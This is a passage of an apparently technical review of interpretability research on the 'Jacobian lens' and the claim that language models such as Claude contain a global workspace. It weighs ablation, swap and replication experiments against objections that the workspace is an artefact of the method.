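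Counting tokens can also overstate the number of concepts, because a vocabulary may have separate tokens for "dog", "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", so one concept is counted several times. It can understate the number too, because many concepts have no token. Butlin and his co-authors call the model's true workspace, if it has one, "W-space". They suggest that it might contain one representation for "sheepdog" and different ones for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on, distinctions that the J-lens would miss.

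The J-lens misses some contents that affect the model's answers. In a follow-up experiment, Gurnee and colleagues derived directions for longer words from the model's activations just before it would write them. They then asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping the direction for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the answer from Russian to German, but swapping the J-lens vectors for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not. The figure of one or two unrelated words per layer therefore fairly describes what the J-lens finds, but the model could hold quite a different number of ideas at once.

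### Two thoughts at once

If a store is small, one thought should interfere with another. People show this interference when they try to do two demanding tasks at once, and Dehaene and colleagues proposed looking for it in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues reused the task in which the model copies a sentence about a painting while thinking about something else, but gave the model two things to think about.

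The topics of citrus fruits and farm animals hardly interfered with each other. At tokens where one topic appeared in the J-lens top ten, the other also appeared 46 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent in a control that used pairs of prompts with only one topic each.

Citrus fruits and the sum 3² − 2 did interfere with each other. In one example, fruit words appeared partway through "crookedly" and the answer to the sum appeared at "on". Where one of the two was present, the other was also present only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent in the control, which allows for the possibility that each task may favour particular tokens even when the model does it alone. The answer to the sum also reached the J-lens top five less often, in 72 per cent of trials instead of 95.

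This is the best evidence that contents compete, and it would be surprising if the J-space were only a set of separately accessible contents. A calculation seems more likely to keep other content out while it runs than to compete with it for room, since two ordinary concepts fit together easily. The model can also avoid the conflict in a way people can't, because each position in the text has its own J-space. It can represent fruit at one token and do arithmetic at the next. A bottleneck at each position is much less restrictive than one for the whole network.

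### Work that bypasses the store

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether routine tasks bypass the J-space by having the model use the same information for routine and less routine tasks. In one test, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answers about a passage but not the language in which it continued the text. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, for instance, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. The researchers tried similar swaps on eight passages in various languages, and the answers matched the substituted language in nearly every trial.

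The researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage and asked the model whether the language changed partway through. The model still detected the change after they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space, even though the J-space then represented the whole passage as French. Before the swap, "Spanish" had appeared in the J-lens list about equally often in all these tasks. A concept can therefore be in the J-space without affecting what the model is doing, so a J-lens list doesn't reliably show which concepts the model is using.

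The researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens and left the passage unchanged. This fits the explanation that the Spanish words themselves kept the continuation in Spanish, and it could also explain how the model detected the French sentence.

The second test concerned the running count of characters that Claude uses to decide where to break a line. Claude broke lines in about the right places without any numbers appearing in the J-lens list. When the researchers asked how long a line was, Claude answered 46, and numbers appeared in the list at twenty positions in the prompt. When they asked only for the first letter of that number, Claude answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although it never wrote one.

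Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed these answers to 65 and "S" but did not move the line breaks. The unchanged line breaks prove little, because a swap has almost no effect when neither concept is present along its J-lens direction. More importantly, the numbers were already absent from the J-space when the model was breaking lines, so it was using the line length in a form that the J-lens can't detect. It put the number into the J-space only when a question required it. The results were similar across eleven passages.

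### Taking the store away

In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space to see what Sonnet 4.5 could still do. At every token, over a range of layers, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions, except those for words the model was about to say. They tested the model this way on fourteen tasks.

Five tasks were almost unaffected even when the ablation covered the widest range of layers: answering multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, picking an answer out of a passage, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and judging whether a sentence was grammatical. On seven others, performance fell well below that of the smaller model Haiku 4.5. The model could no longer reliably decode a simple cipher, complete analogies, summarise, answer trivia questions, answer two-hop questions, translate or write sonnets. The remaining two tasks used the same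 mathematics problems, but only one let the model write out its steps. The ablation did much less damage on that one, presumably because the model could read intermediate results from what it had written.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that without the J-space a model can still analyse and classify text, but has trouble forming an abstract idea of the context and producing something based on it. This is plausible, but the tasks also differ in a simpler way, which is the kind of answer they required. The model could choose between a few options or copy from the text in all five tasks where performance held up, but had to come up with its own words in the seven where it collapsed. For example, multiple-choice exams and trivia questions both test knowledge, but performance fell only on the trivia questions.

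J-lens directions are by definition directions that lead to words, so removing them might make it harder to find the right word even when no reasoning is involved. Two results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The model could still write out solutions to mathematics problems fairly well, and most of its next-word predictions on ordinary text changed much less than its answers to two-hop questions did. Testing the model on multiple-choice two-hop questions would help distinguish impaired reasoning from difficulty finding words.

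Dehaene and colleagues describe a preliminary result suggesting that the J-space helps hold information over a delay. The first word of each test sequence determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". Ablating the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when many other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

The tasks that a model can still do without the J-space fit workspace theory if they count as routine. But few people would have predicted that a law exam would be routine for a language model and translation would not. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They also suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those a model can do without it. That definition would make the prediction that automatic tasks bypass the workspace true by definition. To test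 the theory, researchers would need a separate measure of how routine a task is, such as how often similar examples occur in the training data.

The same results also support part of the distributed account. Models can still judge grammar, find answers in a passage and make most of their next-word predictions with the strongest J-space contents removed. Language models spend most of their time predicting the next word, so most of their work seems not to depend on a centre, if there is one.

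### Accessible to some questions only

Some information falls between these cases because a model can use it to answer only some questions. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied how a model keeps track of several characters in a text. (Lindsey also worked on the J-space study.) They had the open model Qwen3-32B read descriptions of eight characters, each with one of fifteen traits, such as patience or ambition. At the end of each sentence, they tried to use the model's activations to identify the traits of all the characters described so far.

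A model might represent "patient" differently depending on whether the patient character is the current subject or an earlier one. Bogdan and Lindsey allowed for this by training a probe with several classifiers, which they call slots. For each character, the probe calculates

p = softmax(Σ_k α_k W_kᵀ h)

where h is the activation, W_k is the matrix that slot k uses to score the fifteen traits, and α_k is the weight that a trained router gives to slot k for that character. The result p is a probability for each trait. Nobody told the probe what the slots were for. In training, one of them came to specialise in the current character and another in the character just before. The two slots read from almost unrelated directions (the correlation between their weights was 0.11). So while the model reads about Bob, the same vector contains Bob's trait in one form and the trait of the previous character,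 Alice, in another.

The next experiments used short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." to test which processes use the second form. In the first, the researchers patched in activations for Bob's sentence from a prompt where somebody else came before him. This affected the model's answer when asked who came after Alice. In another, they steered the model at the word "cool" as if the previous character had been uncool, and it became more likely to report that two neighbours had opposite traits.

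Direct questions gave a different result. The researchers took a list in which nobody was tall, replaced the activations for Bob's sentence with those from a prompt where Alice was tall, and asked the model whether anyone in the list was tall. This patch had virtually no effect, although a probe could have read Alice's height from those activations. Patching Alice's own sentence did change the answer. Both results were the same when the model had to name the tall character.

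The model can therefore use its representation of Alice's height at Bob's sentence to compare neighbours, but not to say whether anyone is tall. Gurnee and colleagues see a parallel with their own results, in which a model also has the same information in two forms and can report only one. But whether any neighbours have opposite traits is an unusual, explicit question that should need the workspace, and the model answered it partly by using the form it can't report. This fits better with a set of contents accessible in different ways than with a single store open to every process.

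Perhaps the model ignores the second form only because it can always go back to Alice's sentence instead. Bogdan and Lindsey also tested sentences that make this harder, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Here the model has to connect the single word "food" to two people in two different ways. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and much larger open models often got it wrong. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence.

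Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually got the difficult version right. A model could score up to 75 per cent by storing one connection for each object and guessing the other, so only scores above that are good evidence that it stored both. Bogdan and Lindsey don't know how the newer models do it. The models may keep both connections at the word "food" in a form they can use to answer any question, which would mean that more capable models have a more general store. Or they may keep one connection at "food" and the other at the full stop, which would avoid holding both in one place.

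## Whether the workspace is real or produced by the measuring method

Butlin and his co-authors point out a selection effect that is also a reason to doubt that Anthropic found a workspace at all. A method that selects directions for their effect on the output may find influential directions in any network.

Suppose a network consists of a thousand separate circuits, each handling one concept and sharing no information with the others. The J-lens would find a thousand directions, each of which makes the network more likely to output the word for its concept. Adding one of these directions to the activations would make the network report that concept. A researcher might call these directions a workspace, although the network has only a thousand separate paths to the output.

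### What averaging selects

Another version of the objection is that the gradients of any trained network carry meaning. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) changed how several open models compute their gradients and found that the Jacobian for a single input then reproduced the model's prediction almost exactly. A matrix that contains so much information about the output will look meaningful however the model works. But the J-lens averages over many inputs, which cancels out much of this information.

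Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out what survives the averaging. Take a small push of fixed size along a direction v. The size of its effect in the averaged Jacobian J is the product of three factors:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the push's effect on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the effects agree, ρ_τ across later positions and ρ_c across contexts. Suppose a push along one direction changes some number in the final layer by +1 in each of two contexts, while a push along a second direction changes it by +3 in one context and −3 in the other. The average changes are +1 and 0, so the J-lens picks up the first direction and misses the second, even though the second direction's effects are three times as large.

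This accounts for some results that look like signs of a workspace. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction can survive the averaging no matter how little of the variation in the activations it explains, so the J-space's small share of that variation is not evidence of a selective store. The J-lens also favours content whose effect stays the same from word to word, such as a topic, over content that changes with every word, such as a part of speech. It would therefore tend to show citrus fruits when Claude thinks about them while copying a sentence about a painting.

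Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on two-layer transformers that predict artificial sequences governed by three hidden quantities. The main J-lens directions aligned with these quantities, nearly always in the predicted order. Few people would think such a small network has a global workspace, so finding meaningful J-lens directions can't be enough to show that a network has one. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has a workspace.

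The average may also depend mostly on a small fraction of the pairs of positions it covers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that these pairs supply most of the Jacobian's strength, and proposes discarding the rest as noise. However, Anthropic got similar results when it took medians instead of means, held the attention weights fixed or changed the mix of prompts, so the J-lens doesn't seem to depend on the details of how it is computed.

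None of this explains why swapping "France" for "China" changes the model's answers to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan, depending on the question. The J-lens selects a direction because it promotes the same word in many contexts, but the swap experiments measure effects that differ between questions, which averaging tends to remove. Butlin and his co-authors say nobody could have predicted this range of effects from the definition of J-lens vectors. The imaginary network could still pass the test if its "France" circuit answered every question about France, so the result is stronger evidence that the model can use each concept flexibly than it is that all the concepts share a store.

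### Whether the claim is falsifiable

In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (The Intrinsic Perspective), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects to the definition of the workspace. Traditional versions of global workspace theory require separate modules and signals that feed back, which language models lack. Hoel says that Anthropic dropped most of these requirements and kept only what naturally goes with the ability to report. He argues that a deflationary description then fits nearly every result. For example, "broadcast" might mean only that later layers tend to use highly reportable information, and the J-space might be an inner monologue or just a steady conversion of the model's internal processing into output. Hoel's main concern is consciousness, and he thinks a theory of consciousness based on reportability alone would be trivial.

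The last of these descriptions, that the J-space only turns processing into output, wrongly predicts that removing the direction for a word will always make the model less likely to say it. Dehaene and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude read passages that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The researchers asked Claude to name either the implied country or a different one. When they ablated the J-lens vector for the implied concept in late workspace layers, Claude became less likely to say the word in both cases. When they ablated it in early workspace layers, Claude could still name the concept, but when told to avoid the word, it said it about five times as often. This suggests that in early layers the vector helped Claude avoid the word, even though the J-lens had selected it for promoting that word.

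The charge applies more strongly to how researchers can explain failures. Both of Anthropic's explanations for the failed number swaps, for example, are consistent with the workspace being real. Such explanations are acceptable only if something measured beforehand predicts the failure. Anthropic has such a measure for swaps, the strength of the original concept along its J-lens vector, but none that predicts which tasks will need the J-space.

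### Splitting a concept in two

A fairer test starts with directions that nobody chose for their effect on words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers recorded Claude's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about" a given concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each resulting vector c into two parts:

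c = c_J + c_R

The first part, the J-space component c_J, is the best approximation to c found using 16 J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, and c_R is the remainder. c_J typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance.

They then repeated the experiment in which Claude thinks of something, such as a sport, and names it. Swapping along c_J, the J-space part, moved the replacement into the top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 88 per cent for pure J-lens vectors and 5 per cent for c_R, the remainder. The researchers also planted each part as a thought for Claude to detect. The J-space part worked nearly as well as a pure J-lens vector, but Claude rarely reported the remainder, even at several times the strength.

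So not every direction associated with a concept will make the model report it. But c_J is by construction the part closest to words, so one would expect it to control which word the model says. The researchers also scaled all the edits to the same size. Variance grows with the square of length, so a part with 6.5 per cent of the variance has about a quarter of the length of the whole vector (√0.065 ≈ 0.25). Equal scaling therefore strengthens c_J almost fourfold relative to c_R. The test compares the effects of the two parts at equal strength, which may differ from their effects in normal use.

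Two-hop questions are a harder test because the answer isn't the word for the concept. For an unspoken step such as "China", the researchers averaged activations over prompts that hinted at China in different ways and asked different things about it. They then subtracted the average for all the concepts in the test. This time the J-space part, built from 25 J-lens vectors, accounted for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Across 90 questions, swapping this part for another concept's gave the new concept's answer in 61 per cent of cases, about the same as swapping pure J-lens vectors (60 per cent). Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent.

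That 28 per cent is too much to ignore. The remainder might affect the answer without going through the J-space, or later layers might recompute the concept from it and write the concept into the J-space. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the remainder while holding the concept's J-space coordinates at their values from the unedited run. Success fell to 6 per cent. In the naming experiment, the same restriction reduced the remainder's effect to zero. They conclude that any effect the remainder has passes through the J-space.

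This may go too far, because the restriction leaves the old concept in the J-space as well as keeping the new one out. If a question is about China and the swap puts "France" into the remainder, the J-space still represents "China" at its original strength, which may outweigh "France". A cleaner experiment would remove both concepts from the J-space and then swap them in the remainder. If the answer still changed, the remainder would be able to affect it independently of the J-space.

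In Claude, swapping the concept takes effect before swapping the answer does, which shows that the vector for the concept does not merely encode the answer. But a chain of steps that served only one kind of question would produce the same order.

### Reading the same layers in other ways

If the J-space were a product of gradients, a method without gradients should not find it. The logit lens uses none, and Gurnee and colleagues say it captures much of the same content, though less reliably. In the first third of the network, the two lenses' vectors are almost perpendicular. Between about 38 and 58 per cent of the way through, their cosine similarity rises to around 0.7 (1 would mean they point the same way). The J-lens found known intermediate steps only slightly more often than the logit lens in two-hop questions and word associations, but its advantage was much larger for translation,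 arithmetic, poetry and spelling mistakes.

The methods differed more clearly when the researchers intervened. On two-hop questions, ablating the J-lens vector for the unspoken concept disturbed the model's output about twice as much as ablating the corresponding vector from the logit lens or the tuned lens. Swaps along J-lens vectors also succeeded more often in all three Claude models.

The tuned lens tends to show the answer at layers where the model has represented only an intermediate step. A simplified case shows why a fitted map does this. Let x be the strength of "Mars" at some layer, and suppose it is always close to 0 or 1. A later layer adds "red" whenever x is above 0.5. In the data, "red" follows whenever "Mars" is present, so a line fitted to the data has a slope of about 1, and the tuned lens shows "red" as soon as the model has represented "Mars". The J-lens uses the Jacobian,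 which measures the slope at the actual values of x. Near 0 or 1, a tiny change in x doesn't cross the threshold, so the slope is 0 and the J-lens shows only "Mars".

If x is normally distributed, some values fall right at the threshold, where the slope is extremely steep, and the average slope equals the slope of the fitted line. By Stein's lemma, the same equality holds for any well-behaved function of normally distributed inputs. Ostrow and colleagues reject an earlier analysis that used the lemma to treat the J-lens as roughly a fitted map, because transformer activations are far from normally distributed, with a few values much larger than the rest. Anthropic's results support this objection, since the J-lens and the tuned lens give quite different readings until the last few layers.

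The logit lens is therefore good evidence that the J-space doesn't come from gradients alone. But it can't show that the model computes in units that match words, because all of these lenses translate activations into the model's vocabulary.

### Results from other models

Nanda, Blank and Bhatia tested which findings carry over to another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They built their J-lens without the first four tokens of each prompt, because the activations there were unusually large, and wrote new questions that Qwen could answer. For comparison, they also tried the logit lens, the final answer, and the Chinese word for the intermediate concept.

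| Test | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item | Weak positive effect of swaps |
| Holding a thought while copying text | Moderate success |
| Intermediate concepts in another language | Replicated for both reading and swapping |
| Spelling mistakes | Replicated |
| Word association | Low scores, though related words ranked much higher |
| Two-hop questions | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
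| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic in several steps | Failed |

Nanda considers the core claims replicated. He counts word association as a success because the test accepted only one correct word for each item. But the J-lens worked best where the hidden concept was close to the text, such as the correct form of a misspelled word, and worst where the model had to use the result of one step in the next. The replication is therefore much stronger evidence that Qwen's activations contain readable concepts than that Qwen reasons with them.

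Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". The team unexpectedly found these tokens in the J-lens list when Qwen read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. At the end of a line of verse, they appeared shortly before "song" or "poem". Qwen normally explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but when the researchers steered it away from these phrases, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. An artefact would be unlikely to produce such a sensible pattern. The evidence that the phrases help Qwen interpret the text is preliminary, though, because the researchers chose these example replies by hand, used two prompts for each kind of ambiguity, and found that ablating the phrases had little effect.

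A test on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave the opposite result from Anthropic's test. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes arithmetic problems that included a value, which the model accepted in some runs and not in others. The researchers swapped either the J-space part of the activation or the rest of it between these runs. Swapping the J-space part changed none of the answers, but swapping the rest reduced the rate at which the model accepted the value from 47 per cent to zero. A random change of the same size outside the J-space reduced it only to 35 per cent.

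The J-lens list contained "but", "instead" and "incorrectly", which look like a judgment about the value. Yet the J-space had no influence on whether the model accepted the value. When the researchers split the activations with a sparse autoencoder rather than the J-lens, both parts had some influence. The J-lens had isolated the influential part more cleanly, but that part was outside the supposed workspace.

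This result comes from one decision in one small model, and accepting a value may be routine for that model. Larger Claude models are better at holding a concept in mind, so an 8-billion-parameter model may have less of a workspace or none. Still, Anthropic's most important control failed in an open model, and the Qwen replication doesn't offset that failure because it didn't include the same test of the remainder. The evidence that silent reasoning depends on the J-space comes almost entirely from Claude.

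### What a list of words leaves out

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the restriction to single tokens among the J-lens's limitations. This restriction causes problems with longer names and duplicates, and it can also make the J-lens miss numbers. Many models split numbers into digits, so a model might have a direction for 22 without a token for it. The J-lens also assigns vectors to punctuation marks and bits of computer code, which hardly stand for concepts. At some positions the researchers can't make sense of the top words, and they haven't measured how often this happens.

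Nanda expects these errors to matter more for interventions than for reading. Ablating an imprecise vector removes only part of a concept, and strengthening the intervention to compensate also amplifies the error. A failed ablation is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

A list of words also doesn't show who did what to whom. "The model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model" involve the same concepts. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the J-space distinguishes such sentences in Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models. They wrote sets of sentences in which a person, such as a doctor, either did something or had it done to them, varying the word order and grammar so that neither revealed the roles. A simple classifier identified the roles almost perfectly from the full residual stream. It did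 little better than chance when given only the J-space part, and worse than when given a random set of directions of the same capacity.

They also pushed the activations toward one role or the other. Let G be the gap between how strongly the model names the doctor as the one who acted when that is true and when it is false. If the J-space stores roles, a push toward "acted" should mainly affect the sentences where the doctor didn't act, and a push the other way should mainly affect the rest. Both pushes would then narrow the gap. If the J-space holds only a bag of concepts, each push should affect both kinds of sentence equally and leave G unchanged. Dawlah and colleagues calculated

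binding score = −(ΔG₊ + ΔG₋) / 2

where ΔG₊ and ΔG₋ are the changes in G after the two pushes. If G starts at 4 and each push reduces it to 2, the score is 2. In two of the three models, the pushes changed what the model said about roles. But the binding score was no higher than for control pushes of the same strength. Removing the ten most active J-lens directions specifically damaged the tracking of roles in only one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT.

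These results are a serious problem for treating the J-space as the place where a model does its thinking, since a store that can't distinguish the deceiver from the deceived would be little use for reasoning about either. The models clearly represent the roles somewhere. They may store them outside the workspace, or the true workspace may have separate directions for a doctor who acts and a doctor who is acted on, as Butlin and his co-authors suggest. Dawlah and colleagues didn't test Claude.

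### Results that would count against a workspace

To test the selection objection, researchers would need to compare J-lens vectors with directions that have equally large and consistent effects on later layers but don't correspond to a few particular words. They could match the directions using the three factors that Ostrow and colleagues identified. If swapping content along the comparison directions redirected two-hop answers just as well, influence alone would explain Anthropic's results.

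A second comparison would use a network known to have no workspace. Researchers could build one with separate circuits for capitals, languages and currencies, each representing countries in a format the others do not use, and run all the J-lens tests on it. If this network passed, passing the tests would not show that Claude has a workspace.

The claim would also be weaker if the remainder regularly controlled flexible reasoning in large, capable models, as it controlled the decision in Llama. Such tests are now fairly easy to run, because *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides ready-made J-lenses for eight models, along with a variant that calculates gradients differently. On the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, Nanda's team needed about an hour on eight graphics processors to build a usable J-lens from four prompts.

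The last possibility is that the J-space approximates something more definite. Gurnee and colleagues propose measuring how far any activation is from the nearest point in the J-space, which would let researchers compare versions built from different vocabularies. If there is a true workspace, the versions should become more and more alike as researchers add phrases and longer names to the vocabulary. If each addition produced a substantially different space, there would be little reason to believe a true workspace exists.

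## Where in the network content is made widely available

If training gives a language model a workspace, it should be possible to locate the workspace in the network. It could be a band of layers, a group of attention heads or neurons, certain tokens in the text, or a set of directions that many components share. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes evidence on all of these, and later studies have checked some of this evidence on other models.

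### The middle layers

Every layer has its own J-lens vectors, but in some layers they carry no recognisable content. To find out where they do, Gurnee and colleagues first compared the layers with each other. At each layer, they measured how similar the vector for each word is to the vector for every other word. This gives a table in which "spider" might be close to "ant" and far from "France". They then compared the tables for every pair of layers, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA):

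CKA = Σ_ij K_ij L_ij / √(Σ_ij K_ij² × Σ_ij L_ij²)

K and L are the two tables with their row and column averages subtracted. CKA is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated. The layers of Sonnet 4.5 fell into three blocks, which the paper calls sensory (roughly the first third of the network), workspace (a long middle stretch) and motor (the last few layers).

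CKA compares the relations between concepts, not their directions. Rotating all the vectors at one layer in the same way would leave both the table and the CKA unchanged. A block therefore shows that a stretch of layers organises concepts similarly, but "spider" could still point in a different direction at each layer.

Four other measures changed at about the same depths:

- **Predicting the next word.** The J-lens list almost never contains the model's next word in the early layers. It does so slightly more often from the start of the middle block, and much more often in the last few layers.
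- **Peakedness.** Excess kurtosis measures how far a few words stand out from the rest. It is 0 for scores that follow a bell curve, and about 995 if one word in a thousand scores 1 and the others score 0. In Sonnet it is near 0 for the first third of the network, then rises, and falls again at the end.
- **Persistence.** In the middle layers, the top word often stays at the top over several neighbouring tokens, as a topic would. In the early and final layers, it changes from token to token almost as much as it would by chance.
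- **Dimensionality.** The early J-lens vectors lie in a small part of the residual stream's space. At the start of the middle block they spread out to fill most of it.

Together, these measures place the workspace between about 38 and 92 per cent of the network's depth, but both edges are approximate. The researchers sampled only 25 layers, about four percentage points apart, which makes the changes look sharper than they are. They also acknowledge that they chose the upper edge partly after the fact and have no principled way to distinguish content in the workspace from a word the model is about to output.

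### Whether the early layers are empty

All these measures depend on the J-lens, so the first third of the network may seem empty only because the lens misses content there. The lens estimates a layer's effect on the end of the network, and the early layers are furthest from that end. The low dimensionality is another reason for doubt. If the vectors for tens of thousands of words lie in a small subspace, many of them point in similar directions, and the lens may be unable to distinguish "spider" from "France" even if the layer does. The logit lens and the tuned lens can't show whether the J-lens is missing content, because neither gives meaningful readings at these depths.

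A layer's distance from the lens's target can create a false impression that content is building up. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied Huginn, a small model with two initial layers, four layers that run repeatedly (16 times in their tests), and two final layers. They fitted several J-lenses, each aimed at the end of a different round. Each lens could read content only in the one or two rounds before its target. When Huginn was asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, the lens aimed at round 4 ranked "Tokyo" first in rounds 2 and 3, and the lens aimed at the end of the network ranked it first in rounds 14 and 15.

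With only four lenses, Huginn seemed to hold steadily more content as its computation proceeded. This growth was an artefact, because when Wang and Reid added a lens for every round, so that no layer was far from a target, the amount hardly changed over eleven rounds in the middle. The first stretch of layers still held far less than the later ones (5 occupied slots, compared with 31 to 44), so the sparse beginning was not an artefact. Anthropic could run a similar check on Claude by aiming a J-lens at a layer just above the suspected boundary.

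Some evidence from Claude doesn't involve the J-lens. When the researchers gave Sonnet a blend of two country names, its activations began to settle on one of them at around 38 per cent of the network's depth. At this point, the weights of the attention heads also become somewhat more selective about the output of individual neurons, then less so soon afterwards. Other researchers have independently described a "synergistic core" in the middle layers of language models. These findings make it likely that something changes about a third of the way through the network, but they don't suggest that the earlier layers hold nothing a model could report.

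*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the second point. It tested four models from Bielik, a family of Polish language models, for signs that a name was familiar to them. Spectral entropy, a measure of how activity spreads out, gave its clearest signal between 48 and 77 per cent of the depth in all four. Two similar measures had no range of depths in common. A simple classifier could recognise familiar names from about 20 per cent of the depth onward. So early layers can contain information that a model might be asked about, though a classifier can't show whether the rest of the network can use it there.

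### How far the band extends in other models

Estimates for other models vary a lot. In Qwen3.6-27B (64 layers), Wang and Reid looked for words that were relevant to a question about the largest land animal but appeared in neither the question nor the answer. They found none below layer 20 and many between layers 24 and 48, or 38 to 75 per cent of the depth. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) places the band in the same model between layers 8 and 59, starting 16 layers earlier. For Gemma-3-12B, it gives layers 6 to 44 out of 48. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* uses a band that starts only at layer 19 of 32.

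The two estimates for Qwen differ mainly because the researchers looked for different things. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* bases its band on the geometry of the J-lens vectors and how long their readings persist, and fixed it before looking at any task results. This guards against choosing a band to fit the results, but it doesn't show that the model uses the content at layer 8. Wang and Reid's finding of no relevant words below layer 20 also depends on how strongly a word had to be present for them to count it.

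Nanda's team repeated the CKA analysis on Qwen3.6-27B and found less distinct blocks. There were four or five, and the supposed workspace consisted of two or three that overlapped. The number of prompts used to fit the lens probably does not explain such differences, because *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* found a broad division between early and late layers in Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles images as well as text, even with a lens fitted to a single prompt.

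The upper edge is also unclear. On a question about sport, unspoken sport words filled 123 slots in Qwen's middle layers and none in the last eight, though the words of the answer remained. But on a question about the largest land animal, unspoken words persisted almost to the last layer. Csordás, Manning and Potts found in 2025 that layers in the second half of several open models contribute much less to later computation than layers in the first half. If J-space content is still readable at 90 per cent of Qwen's depth, there may be few later components that use it for anything except choosing a word.

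A model can also go through the same stage several times. Ouro, the other looped model that Wang and Reid studied, runs all its 48 layers four times. Layers 24 to 40 held more content than the other layers on every loop, although the difference was modest (22 slots per layer compared with 17 on the last loop). On a question about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, these layers contained only words like "footwear" on the first loop but contained "Italy" from the second loop on.

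In Ouro, the same layers make content widely available in every loop, but the model has to recompute that content each time. The representation of "Italy" changes form between loops. Ouro's training makes the state at the end of each loop readable as output words, and the next loop works out "Italy" again from that state. An ablation or swap therefore has to cover all the remaining loops, or the model restores the original concept.

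### Different uses at different depths

Claude's middle layers don't all use a concept in the same way. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which croissants and a famous iron tower implied France, and Claude had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the later middle layers (75 to 92 per cent of the depth) made Claude less likely to say "France" in both tasks, while removing it from the earlier ones (38 to 54 per cent) mainly made Claude say "France" when it had to name a different country.

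Gurnee and colleagues used 63 such items, all of which Claude could handle under both instructions before the ablation. General damage doesn't explain the early effect, because an equally strong change to the vector for another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect.

The result is evidence against treating the whole band as a single store with one function. If the late vectors mostly prepare Claude to say a word, the part of the band where concepts guide thought may end well before 92 per cent.

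It is less obvious how Claude can still name France after losing the early vector. Later layers may infer it again from the croissants and the tower, or the rest of the activation may carry enough information about it. Either way, content can reach the output without its vector being present in the early layers of the band.

### What the neurons respond to

Content in the band is widely available only if many components respond to it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this for MLP blocks with a measure they call MLP gain. Take a direction v of length 1 at layer ℓ, feed it to the next layer's MLP block, and compare the length of the output with what random directions produce:

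gain(v) = ‖MLP_ℓ+1(v)‖ / median of ‖MLP_ℓ+1(u)‖ over random directions u

If a typical random direction produces an output of length 0.3 and "spider" produces one of length 3, "spider" has a gain of 10. The gain of J-lens vectors is about 1 before the band, rises to roughly 10 within it, and falls again in the last layers. Directions that single neurons write to have a gain near 1 throughout, so MLP blocks don't amplify everything that other neurons produce.

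The measure is somewhat artificial because a block normally receives a direction mixed with everything else in the stream, and its response depends on the mixture. Gain also measures how strong the response is but not how many neurons take part, so a gain of 10 could come from a few very sensitive neurons, which would hardly count as broadcast.

A second test addresses this by examining individual neurons. For each neuron, the researchers found the direction closest to its weights among J-lens vectors and an equal number of directions from neurons in adjacent layers. The closest match was a J-lens vector for about 15 per cent of neurons before the band and 60 to 65 per cent within it. Chance would give 50 per cent. They also sorted the features of a sparse autoencoder into six equal groups by how closely each aligned with a few J-lens vectors. At the peak, 42 per cent of neurons had input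 weights that best matched a feature in the most closely aligned group, compared with 6 per cent for the least aligned group.

This is evidence of wide influence, but the selection effect that Butlin and his co-authors raised applies here too. Sorting features by their alignment with J-lens vectors doesn't remove it.

The preference for J-space directions is spread over a large share of the neurons in the band, which counts against a small population of neurons dedicated to the workspace. If such a population existed, most neurons should ignore these directions and a few should respond to them strongly. J-space directions match neurons' input weights most strongly early in the band and their output weights most strongly late, which also fits the avoidance experiment. Many neurons seem to use J-space content soon after it appears, while more of the writing happens as the model prepares to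 choose a word.

### Heads that copy

MLP blocks work on one position at a time, so broadcast across a text depends on attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads that specialise in copying J-space content, which they call broadcast heads. What a head copies depends on the product of its matrices W_O and W_V. They scored each head in the band on two properties:

- **Gain** is the average length of W_O W_V v over all J-lens vectors v, divided by the same average for random directions.
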